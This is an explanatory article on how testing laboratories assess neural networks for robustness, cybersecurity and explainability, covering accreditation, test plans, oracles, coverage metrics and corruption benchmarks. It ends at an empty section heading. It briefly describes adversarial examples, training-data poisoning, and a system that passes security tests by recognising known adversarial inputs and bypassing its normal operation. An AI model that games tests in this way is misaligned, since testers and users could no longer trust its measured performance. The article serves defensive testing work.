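# Evaluating neural networks for robustness, cybersecurity and explainability in a testing laboratory

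## What does a testing laboratory for neural networks do?

A testing laboratory for neural networks runs defined tests on a network and the software and hardware around it, and reports the results. It is normally independent of the developer, the company that built the system and submits it for testing. Most customers first want to know how accurate the system is. Laboratories also test robustness, cybersecurity and explainability, which need their own methods. State institutes and commercial testing groups in Europe and Asia offer these tests for products such as surveillance cameras, medical devices and chatbots.

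A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian", through many simple calculations. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next units. Large networks have billions of weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs mostly match the right answers.

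In ordinary software, a reader can often find the line of code that governs a decision, such as one that closes a valve above 90 degrees. A neural network's code describes little more than how to multiply and add, and two networks with identical code can behave quite differently because their weights differ. Researchers can read the weights, but they cannot yet, in general, work out from them how a network will respond to a new input. Testers therefore run the network and observe its outputs. They cannot try every input, because the number of possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels has more than 7,000 digits. Except in the narrow cases where mathematical proof is possible, every laboratory tests a sample, and much of the skill lies in choosing inputs that will make a weak network fail.

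### Robustness, cybersecurity and explainability

A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays can illustrate robustness, cybersecurity and explainability. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of an upgrade to a new X-ray machine. The new images differ slightly in format or presentation from the training data, so the network may start to miss cases even though the patients are the same and nobody intended harm.

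Cybersecurity is how well the network and the software around it withstand attack. An attacker might slip mislabelled X-rays into the training data, so that the network learns to overlook a disease.

Explainability is how well people can get an accurate and useful account of why the system produced an output. Some medical imaging products display a heat map meant to show which parts of an image most influenced the output. Suppose the map highlights the lungs, but the network has learned to rely on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. The doctor would then trust the output because of a false explanation, and a test of the explanation should detect the error.

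Different groups draw the line between robustness and cybersecurity in different places. Adversarial examples are hard to classify because of this. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. For instance, someone changes a few pixels of the X-ray, too slightly for a radiologist to notice, and the network wrongly reports a healthy chest. Machine-learning researchers treat resistance to such changes as a type of robustness. They call it "adversarial robustness" and distinguish it from non-adversarial robustness, which the example of the new X-ray machine illustrates.

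European law instead separates robustness from cybersecurity by intention. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues read its fourth paragraph, on robustness, as covering accidental errors and faults, and its fifth, on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate attempts by outsiders to change what the system does. Adversarial examples therefore count as a cybersecurity matter. The article does not list explainability among its requirements.

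Nolte and colleagues call the split between accidental and deliberate threats artificial. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both, yet the AI Act accepts a certificate under that older law as evidence of cybersecurity under Article 15, so far as the certificate covers the same requirements. Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas most machine-learning research measures a model on its own. A company that commissions a test therefore needs the list of tests, not just the word "robustness" on a quotation, to know whether the laboratory will attack the network or only add noise to its inputs.

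Well before the Act, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin (2020) described robustness and explainability as key elements of a future law on AI in *From technical to policy solutions*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They wanted methods for assessing robustness that fit the context of use, an inventory of known vulnerabilities with technical remedies for each, and components designed from the start to be explainable. These would contribute to a set of standards and certification tools, which have been slow to arrive. An international standard that gives only an overview of how to test AI systems took five years and appeared in November 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'*.

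### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Testing, inspection and certification are different jobs, though announcements in this field often don't distinguish between them. Testing means measuring something by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might add a fixed amount of noise to 10,000 X-rays and report that the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 81%. Judging whether 81% is good enough is not part of the test. In an inspection, an examiner looks at an item and judges whether it meets requirements, partly by professional judgement. In certification, a third party states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, and test results are often part of the evidence.

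Accreditation is a finding by an accreditation body, usually a national one, that a laboratory or certifier is competent to carry out a stated list of activities. The body assesses the people who examine the neural network but does not examine the network itself.

Each activity has its own international standard. European Accreditation's *EA Report to IAF ILAC and REGIONS June 2025* (2025) matches each activity to its standard, and Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* shows that the French accreditation body uses the same family of standards. Accreditation bodies must meet a standard too, and KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories* names ISO/IEC 17011 as the basis of the Korean scheme.

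| Activity | What comes out of it | Standard for the body that does it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A measured result | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | A judgement on whether an item meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Certification of products, processes and services | A statement that the product, process or service meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Certification of management systems | A statement that an organisation manages its work as a standard requires | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
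| Accreditation | A finding that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent for listed activities | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The differences matter when a company advertises that its AI is "certified". UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. UKAS described this as the first accreditation in the field. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if the certifier has never run any of its networks. In June 2026, ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020. The lab evaluates robots and other autonomous machines against recognised safety requirements. Its customers are companies that build with NVIDIA's Halos products, so their supplier also inspects their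 machines.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a laboratory

The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), is now in its third edition and applies to laboratories of every kind. New Mexico State University's *Commitment to Quality* describes a laboratory accredited to it for microbiology. The Swiss government office SECO explains that the standard's value for trade comes from agreements under which countries accept one another's accredited results. Because the standard has to fit both bacteria and neural networks, it regulates how a laboratory works and cannot contain a test method for either.

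A testing laboratory must have competent staff. It has to define the knowledge and experience each task needs and keep evidence that the person doing the task has them. This matters in neural network testing because an engineer whose attack fails to fool a network must be able to tell whether the network is robust or the attack was badly tuned.

The methods must be valid, meaning the laboratory has evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. If the laboratory uses a published standard method, it has to verify that it can carry the method out properly. If it develops its own method or modifies a standard one, it has to validate the method, for example by comparing images with computer-generated fog to photographs taken in real fog. Few standard methods have been published for neural networks, so much of the work is validation.

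The laboratory must also be impartial. It must identify and address anything that might bias its results, such as an owner with a stake in the product or staff who helped to develop it.

Finally, the records must let somebody else reconstruct the test. For a network that means the exact version of the weights, the test data, the settings, the random numbers that the test drew, the date and the name of the person who ran it. (The standard also has rules on the content of reports and on how a laboratory turns a measurement into a pass or a fail.)

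Traceability has a stricter meaning in the science of measurement, and neural networks fit it badly. A laboratory thermometer is traceable to the kelvin through an unbroken chain of calibrations, each against a better instrument, but robustness has no comparable unit. In slides on the metrology of AI, Delaborde, of the French laboratory LNE, goes through the usual principles of measurement and asks which units, reference metrics and reference methods apply, and how to calibrate a test bench that exists only in simulation. LNE attributes part of the difficulty to the systems being tested. Because the most important ability of an intelligent system is to adapt, a tester has to characterise the range of conditions in which it works as well as score its performance.

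### Who does the work

LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing, has evaluated AI systems since 2008. It puts its total at more than 1,500, up from the more than 950 given in an earlier brochure. The systems it has evaluated include video surveillance, air traffic management, voice assistants and medical devices. In February 2021, LNE announced state funding for a general platform for evaluating AI, ActuIA reported. The laboratory now has three ways to test a robot or other machine with an onboard neural network.

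The cheapest platform is pure simulation, in which staff can test a virtual copy of the robot in several million variations of its surroundings and repeat any of them exactly. But only the algorithm runs, so the test does not measure delays in the robot's own processor. To measure those delays, LNE places the physical robot inside a 300-degree projection and tracks it with motion capture, so that its virtual twin moves the same way in the simulated scene. The third platform is a physical course with rough ground, labyrinths, handles and valves, based on designs from the US standards institute NIST, plus a climatic chamber. Tests closer to real use cover fewer conditions, so a customer who wants both realism and wide coverage has to pay for more than one platform.

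LNE also audits the security of AI systems, advises developers on metrics and helps them document a system for a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out assessments that the law requires a third party to perform. It certifies AI development processes, with follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months and renewal after three years. With the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the digital regulation centre PEReN, it provides the technical coordination of INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating AI and its security. A report on Vie publique, a French public information site, found that LNE's AI research was lively but its commercial returns were slow to arrive, even though the evaluation platform was in place for the expected AI Act.

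Some of LNE's customers come through the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, a programme that lets small companies and start-ups based in Europe buy tests at a discount. LNE coordinates the French partners in three of the programme's projects. One of these, agrifoodTEF, covers farming and food and advertises LNE's platforms in *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)*. Its catalogue also includes a service that is not a test, a management-system certificate from LNE, described in *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*.

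The big certification groups worked on other products before they moved into AI. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March 2026 that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric system under the AI Act: systems that identify people at a distance, systems that infer emotions, and systems that sort people into categories by their physical traits or behaviour. The announcement shows how loosely the terms are used, since its headline calls DEKRA the first accredited certification body and one of the company's executives calls it the first accredited laboratory. Two weeks later the British Standards Institution (2026) reported a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three kinds of system. It sells tests of algorithms and datasets as a separate service. In October it added schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models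 and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026).

Singapore instead accredits testing firms under a programme made for AI. A minister announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, with a launch due by the third quarter (EDB, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). It opened slightly late, on 14 October. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026; Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026).

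The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, runs the programme. Its assessors check a firm's track record, finances and capacity, and compare the specific testing services it claims to offer with published guidelines, such as the regulator's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* do not mention ISO/IEC 17025, so "accreditation" means something different here than in Paris or Warsaw. Applicants pay no fee, and the status lapses after 12 months unless they renew it. The foundation says that an accredited firm's assessment covers a defined set of risks at one moment, and does not cover later changes to the system or problems that arise when it interacts with other companies' software.

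### What the accreditations cover

An accreditation covers only its scope, the list of activities that the accreditation body has checked. The standard wording in UKAS's *Certificate of Accreditation* limits the finding to "technical competence for a defined scope" and refers the reader to a schedule for the details. The schedule is worth reading because names can mislead readers about what an accreditation covers.

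In June 2026, for example, the Polish research institute NASK announced in *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) that the Polish Centre for Accreditation had accredited its facility under ISO/IEC 17025. Although the facility has "AI" in its name, its accreditation covers only ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for the security of consumer connected devices, and the standard's test method. Testers check that a doorbell or a baby monitor has no universal default password and that it installs updates securely. These checks are useful, but none of them requires the device to contain a neural network.

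Cofrac's accreditation of the French firm CLR Labs comes closer. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* lists the standards the accreditation covers. Some concern presentation attacks, in which an impostor shows the sensor a photograph, a mask or a false finger. Another covers injection attacks, in which the impostor feeds faked images directly into the software. The rest concern the performance of face recognition. Modern face recognition runs on neural networks, so CLR Labs does measure how well such networks resist certain kinds of deception. But its methods are specific to biometrics and would not apply to the pneumonia network.

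A third scope is easy to misread because it covers firms' use of AI in testing, not their ability to test AI systems. In July 2026 CREST, an industry body for security testers, added it as a module to its accreditation for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a customer's systems with permission to find weak points. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reported that ten firms made up the first group.

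The closest thing to a general accreditation for neural networks is in Korea. KOLAS has added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to the scope of a laboratory at Dong-Eui University in Busan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. That document covers how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, whatever they classify. Performance here means how often a classifier is right on a given set of data, which does not by itself show how fast the score falls when the data change, or whether an explanation of the output is true. The newspaper calls the laboratory the first in the south-east of the country to issue accredited reports in the field, which implies that others elsewhere already did. It also reports that the laboratory has issued more than 800 official reports since 2016, but that figure covers all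 22 standards in its scope, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

None of these accreditations specifically covers the robustness or explainability of neural networks. The Dutch accreditations of DEKRA and the British Standards Institution cover robustness indirectly, because an assessment under the AI Act has to consider Article 15, but only for three kinds of biometric system. National registers of accredited laboratories contain thousands of entries, and one of them may list a suitable scope that was never announced in a press release.

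Tests themselves are easier to find. Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* describes a centre that Taiwan's digital ministry opened in 2023, whose provisional test items for language models include explainability, resilience and security. Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association began testing the security of AI models on 1 July 2025, according to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025). LNE offers developers test reports that document robustness and explainability. A laboratory with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for one activity may also legitimately carry out robustness tests outside that scope. The accreditation then gives the customer some reason to trust the laboratory's record-keeping, but very little information about the robustness test. To judge that test, the customer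 has to ask how the laboratory chose its method and what evidence it has that the method works.

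## How does a laboratory decide what to test?

A laboratory chooses its methods in a test plan, which it writes and agrees on with the customer before testing starts. The plan covers the claim to check, the exact version of the system, the conditions in which it has to work, the attacker it faces, the laboratory's access to it, the test data, the test environment and when testing stops.

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates these choices. A company has built a car camera with a neural network that reads speed-limit signs. The company requires the network to get at most 1% of signs wrong in each of four conditions: clear weather, rain, fog and snow. It also worries that an attacker could slightly alter the images on their way from the camera to the network.

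### The claim and the system

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors to start with a specific claim before looking for a suitable test. A claim names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptable result. "The camera is robust to bad weather" is too vague to test. "The camera gets at most 1% of signs wrong in fog" is much better, but the laboratory still has to ask how thick the fog is, how far away the sign is and whether missing a sign counts as an error. It also has to list what the claim leaves out, because a good result in fog doesn't show how well the camera works at night.

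Few customers can pay to test everything, so the laboratory has to set priorities. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), an international technical specification, bases them on risk. Testers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each failure is, and pick tests for the biggest risks. If the camera reads a 30 sign as 80, a car may speed past a school, while the opposite error mostly causes delay and annoyance. The laboratory might therefore count the two errors separately.

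The specification also adds two stages to the usual sequence of software tests. Data quality testing examines the model's data, and model testing examines the model on its own. Both normally come after tests of small pieces of code and before tests of the assembled product.

Testing the assembled product matters because the network is only one of the parts that can fail. *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists others, including the software that prepares the input, the library that runs the network, the graphics processor and any safety mechanism that can overrule the output. For example, if a camera's software shrinks images badly before passing them to the network, a laboratory that feeds the network its own correctly shrunk images will miss the fault. The test plan therefore specifies the version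 of every part, and the result applies only to that combination.

### The conditions and the attacker

The operational domain is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. In the example, these conditions include the weather, the time of day, the distance to the sign, the speed of the car and the dirt on the lens. Five factors with four values each make 1,024 combinations. Many software failures come from two settings interacting, so combinatorial testing covers every pair of values from any two factors at least once, rather than every full combination. Here, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough.

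Such a set is good for finding faults but not for estimating how often they occur. It gives thick fog with a dirty lens about as much weight as a clear afternoon, although drivers meet clear afternoons far more often. ETSI therefore advises testers to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in practice.

For deliberate attacks, the plan needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker might want the network to make any misreading, or a particular one, such as reading 30 as 80. They might know the network's weights or see only its outputs. In the example, they can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The laboratory would need a separate test for an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign.

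### What the laboratory may look at

With black-box access, the laboratory can only submit images and see the readings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the least an auditor should accept, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. The results hold only for the inputs that the auditor tried, and only if the laboratory's copy is the same as the one in the cars, so the paper goes too far when it says that they are sure to match how the system would behave in practice.

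*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for white-box access, which includes the weights and the network's internal calculations, because it makes stronger attacks possible. A tester who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The tester can then shift every pixel at once in the direction that increases the error. Without the weights, the tester has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or attack a substitute network and hope that the same images fool the real one. If a black-box attack fails, the network may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak. White-box access also helps testers investigate why the network fails, for example because it relies on the pole instead of the number.

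Documents, code and training data can reveal problems that are hard to find by running the network. They might show that the training set contains no photographs of snow, or that the developer's engineers recorded failures at dusk that the brochure omits. The 2024 paper calls access to these materials "outside-the-box" access, and auditors can use it to choose their tests. They cannot measure an error rate from this access alone. A laboratory that sees only documents can judge how carefully the developer worked, but it has to rely on the developer's claims about how the camera performs.

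The two papers are compatible because one sets a minimum and the other explains what that minimum misses. For the speed-limit camera, the laboratory should ask for all three kinds of access. If the company refuses to share the weights, the laboratory can still measure errors in fog, but it should say that its attacks were weaker than they could have been.

### Test data that the network has not seen

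ISO/IEC defines test data as separate from training data, which is used to set the weights, and from validation data, which developers use to compare candidate models. The separation matters because a network can perform well on images it was trained on without performing well on new ones. Leakage occurs when test images, or close copies, get into the training data.

Suppose the camera network misreads 2% of new signs and none of the signs it saw in training. If half the test images come from the training set, the measured error rate is 1%. The network then appears to meet the company's requirement even though its error rate on new signs is twice the limit.

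Exact copies are easy to find by computer, but leakage is often less obvious. Two frames from the same video, a tenth of a second apart, are different files showing the same sign in the same light. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the test partly measures memory. It is safer to divide the data by place, so that no road appears in both sets. The safest method is for the laboratory to take new photographs and keep them secret, so that the developer can't train the next version on them.

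A network can also pass unfairly if its developer has built the system to recognise the test. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) warns testers to make sure that the system does not pass by detecting known adversarial examples and bypassing its normal operation. Testing with fresh images also helps prevent this.

### How the tester knows the right answer

To count errors, a tester needs to know the correct output. Software testers call a source of correct answers a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. For a payroll program, the tester can work out the right salary from the rules. But there are no such rules for which patterns of pixels make up a 50 speed limit sign in fog, so the tester needs another source of correct answers.

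The most direct method is a labelled reference, for which people look at each image and write down what the sign says. This takes a lot of labour, and people make mistakes. ISO/IEC notes that even "ground truth", the usual name for such labels, need not match the real world. This matters when the error limit is 1%, because if 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to be exactly at the limit. The laboratory can have two people label each image and a third settle their disagreements.

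Differential testing needs no labels. The tester gives the same inputs to two systems that should agree and investigates every difference. ETSI gives the example of running one network, with the same weights, on two software libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow. If the outputs differ, one library probably has a fault. In the speed-limit test, this is a good way to check that the network in the car behaves like the copy on the laboratory's server. However, the tester won't notice a mistake that both systems make.

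Testers can also use a metamorphic relation, a known effect that a change in the input should have on the output. ETSI gives the example of the sine function, which repeats every 2π. A tester who does not know the sine of 1 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1 and 1 + 2π. Similarly, slightly darkening a photograph of a speed-limit sign should not change the limit a network reads from it.

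Testers have to choose these relations carefully. ETSI suggests that flipping a picture of a handwritten digit should leave the answer unchanged. That works for 0 and 8, but a mirrored 2 looks more like a 5, so the test would wrongly penalise a network that changed its answer. Even a sound relation tests only consistency, so a network that reads every sign as 50 would always pass the darkening test. The laboratory therefore needs labelled images to measure the error rate, and can use the other two methods to search for faults in a much larger number of unlabelled images.

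### Where the test takes place

The claim also determines the test environment. The three platforms at LNE (simulation, a real device in front of a projected scene, and a physical course) would suit different parts of the speed-limit test.

In simulation, the laboratory can search for weak spots by showing the network the same street in thousands of densities of fog. With a projected scene, it can check whether the real camera reads a sign before the car has passed it, and LNE also measures battery life in this setup. But projected rain puts no drops on the lens. On the physical course, LNE can test how well a robot sees and moves in the dark, if the robot fits in the building.

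By the providers' own estimates, physical testing takes longer than testing on a dataset. According to agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments*, LNE's service takes three to twelve months, depending on how complex the system is and how many parameters the customer wants to test. That includes the tests, a report and several meetings to agree the procedure. For tests on a dataset, TEF-Health, a sister project for medical products, says LNE generally needs about two months, which includes checking the quality of the dataset. The Karolinska Institutet in Sweden gives four to six weeks for a typical medical imaging project, but some of its projects develop a model as well as evaluating one.

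### When to stop

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. For a neural network this is almost useless, because nearly every image passes through the same few lines of code. Pei, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons, the small calculating units in the network, instead of lines:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

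The tester chooses the threshold. The coverage formula in ETSI's security report says "for all" inputs instead of "at least one". This is probably a mistake, because adding tests could then lower coverage but never raise it.

Pei and colleagues found some evidence that neuron coverage captures something that code coverage misses. They ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through three networks. The images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the networks' neurons. Other researchers have since proposed finer versions of the measure. One divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach.

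Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test input is for the network, compared with the training data. A photograph of a sign half covered in snow would probably score high. The tester records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons, called an activation trace. In one version, the tester estimates the density of training traces around the new trace, and the surprise is the negative logarithm of that density, so rarer traces score higher. Another version needs less computation and uses distances. The tester finds the closest training trace from the class the network chose, then divides the distance to it by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class. A high ratio means that the input is far from familiar examples of its class, perhaps near the border with another.

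Both measures sound sensible, but the evidence that they help to find faults is weak:

- Dong, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found what their title says.
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test inputs with the number of faults each set revealed. It concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. Coverage based on the distance version of surprise had no statistically significant correlation with faults in any dataset or model.
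- Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier study and confirmed that searching for inputs that raise coverage works less well than attacking the network with gradients.

However, Yang and colleagues also found that retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had uncovered, so the two searches seem to find different faults. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that a detailed view of coverage can help developers understand and debug their networks. A laboratory can reasonably use coverage to look for neglected parts of a network, but 95% coverage is no reason to stop testing. ETSI likewise says that testers should not rely on coverage measures alone.

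ETSI recommends measuring robustness directly, against a goal that the tester sets beforehand. One measure it proposes is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. A small constant suggests that the network is robust, but calculating it can be infeasible. In practice, the laboratory can fix the number of images for each weather condition and the amount of computing for each attack. It has to do this before testing, because a tester who checks the error rate after every image and stops as soon as it drops below 1% may well pass a network whose real rate is higher.

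### The plan for the speed-limit camera

The company and the laboratory in the invented example might agree on this plan:

| Part of the plan | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1% of signs wrong in each weather condition, counting overlooked signs as errors. No limit under attack, where the laboratory only reports what it measures |
| System under test | Camera, image software, network weights and processor, all at version 2.3 |
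| Operational domain | Daylight; clear weather, rain, fog and snow; signs 10 to 50 metres away |
| Threat model | An attacker who knows the weights, wants any misreading and can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 |
| Access | The working camera, the weights and the training records |
| Test data | New photographs from roads that do not appear in the training data |
| Right answers | Two people label each photograph and a third settles disagreements |
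| Environment | Photographs for error rates, simulation to search for weak spots, the real camera in front of a screen for delays |
| Stopping point | A fixed number of photographs per weather condition and a fixed amount of computing per attack |

The laboratory could check this plan for gaps against the 44 "meta-requirements" for robustness audits that Owotogbe and colleagues published in 2026. These requirements apply to any product and cover, among other things, the scope of the claim, the auditor's access and independence, data quality, documentation and the reasons for a new assessment. The speed-limit plan has at least two gaps by this standard. It does not state which changes to the camera would require a new test, and it does not mention parts that the company bought from suppliers.

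To derive the list, the researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and grouped relevant passages from them into 43 requirements. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. About 81% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and no requirement scored low enough for the researchers to drop it. They added a 44th, on components from outside suppliers, after comments from two practitioners.

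The list is useful as a checklist, but the survey is limited evidence of its value. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. They also rated each requirement separately, so they could support all of them without having to prioritise. For example, 87.5% supported checking the data for errors, which few people would oppose. The literature search required words such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed purely technical work. The researchers have not yet tried the requirements in real audits, so nobody knows whether laboratories that follow them find more faults.

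## How is robustness to ordinary disturbances measured?

Most disturbances to a network's inputs are unintentional, such as those caused by fog on a road, dirt on a lens, a hospital's new scanner, or a product's launch in another country. To measure robustness to them, a laboratory runs the network on normal and disturbed inputs and compares how often it is wrong. The comparison is easy, but it is harder to collect enough inputs to measure a small error rate and to produce disturbances that affect the network as real ones would. Changes chosen by an attacker need other methods, which the next section covers.

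### The standard procedure

Two ISO documents with the main title *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* describe the procedure. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) covers statistical methods and sets requirements, but it is still a draft. ISO closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026, and its catalogue lists the document as under development.

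The 2021 report breaks an assessment into six steps. The testers state the robustness goal, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the network has met the goal. If it hasn't, they return to an earlier step, where they may add goals or change the metrics. A laboratory has to be careful about changing metrics, because testers who keep doing so after bad results will eventually find one that the network passes.

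The draft describes two ways to choose the disturbances. Testers can start from the operational domain and break it down into weather, lighting and road conditions, or start from failures in the field and work back to the causes. They must test each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations.

Each disturbance also needs a severity, preferably in physical units so that another laboratory can reproduce it, such as "visibility of 100 metres" rather than "heavy fog".

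The test data may consist of pairs or of two separate sets. The two items in a pair differ only in the disturbance. If the laboratory adds computer-generated fog to a photograph of a street and keeps the original, any change in the output comes from the fog. Two separate sets, such as 2,000 photographs from clear days and 2,000 from foggy days, are easier to collect on real roads, but they also differ in other ways; for example, the foggy photographs may all come from the same valley in November.

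The simplest measure is the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = accuracy on undisturbed inputs − accuracy on disturbed inputs

Suppose the speed-limit network makes 4 errors on 2,000 photographs from clear days and 14 on 2,000 in fog. Its accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.3%, a drop of 0.5 percentage points. Under the draft, the network counts as robust to fog if the drop is below a threshold that the testers set and justified beforehand. But a network that misreads 10% of signs in all weathers has a drop of zero, so it would count as perfectly robust. It would fail the company's limit of 1% errors in each condition. The laboratory can report both the drop in accuracy and the error rate in each condition.

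### ImageNet-C and later benchmarks

Testing many disturbances at several severities produces a long table of error rates. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known way to condense such a table. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, consists of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, altered by 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression.

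Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

corruption error for one type = sum of the network's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities

mean corruption error = average of the corruption errors for the 15 types

If a network's error rates in the five densities of fog add up to 170% and AlexNet's add up to 250%, the network's corruption error for fog is 170/250, or 68%. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from each of its error rates in fog, so that it measures only the deterioration caused by the fog.

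The two versions can give different impressions of progress. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, which means it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. Its error rate on clean images was 45% lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet networks, which suggests that the newer networks handled corruptions such as fog better mainly because they were more accurate on all images.

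The average is also a poor summary for a product test, because it gives JPEG compression as much weight as fog, whatever the product is for, and good scores on 14 types of disturbance can hide a very poor score on the fifteenth. The laboratory testing the speed-limit camera should therefore report each condition separately.

ImageNet-C has also become too easy. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that modern networks learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression. A high score may therefore mean only that a network has seen these corruptions before. They designed six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as mosaics, which replace each small tile of a photograph with another picture of similar colour. They tested 58 networks and 19 people, and the best networks matched or beat the best people. One large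 network scored 99.8% on clean images but 45.2% on the mosaics. Training it on the distortions raised its mosaic score to 80.6%.

That rise is a problem for a benchmark that measures how well networks perform in unfamiliar conditions, but it matters less to a laboratory testing a product. If the camera has to work in fog, its developer should train it on photographs of fog, provided that the laboratory tests it on different ones.

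In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested networks that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They used 42 corruptions at three severities and seven simple changes, such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The largest drop in accuracy for any network was 34 percentage points. Mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered the accuracy of nine networks by an average of 8.1 points on one set of questions. A severe reduction in brightness, which looks much worse to a person, lowered it by 1.6 points. Testers therefore can't judge by eye which disturbances are worth testing.

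The large drops are convincing, but the small ones are less so. The benchmark treats a drop of up to one percentage point as harmless. That is about nine of the 869 questions in that set, and chance alone can produce a difference of that size. Picking the worst of 133 settings also exaggerates the drop, because the worst result is partly due to chance.

Accuracy can even rise when the image gets worse. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which tested 13 models with 19 types of corruption. Mild corruption turned some wrong answers into right ones while making the predictions less stable. Because they deliberately selected images on which corruption changes the predictions, their results don't show how often this happens. With paired images, a laboratory can count both new errors and corrections. The speed-limit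 network's ten extra errors in fog, for example, might be twelve new errors minus two corrections.

### New places and new equipment

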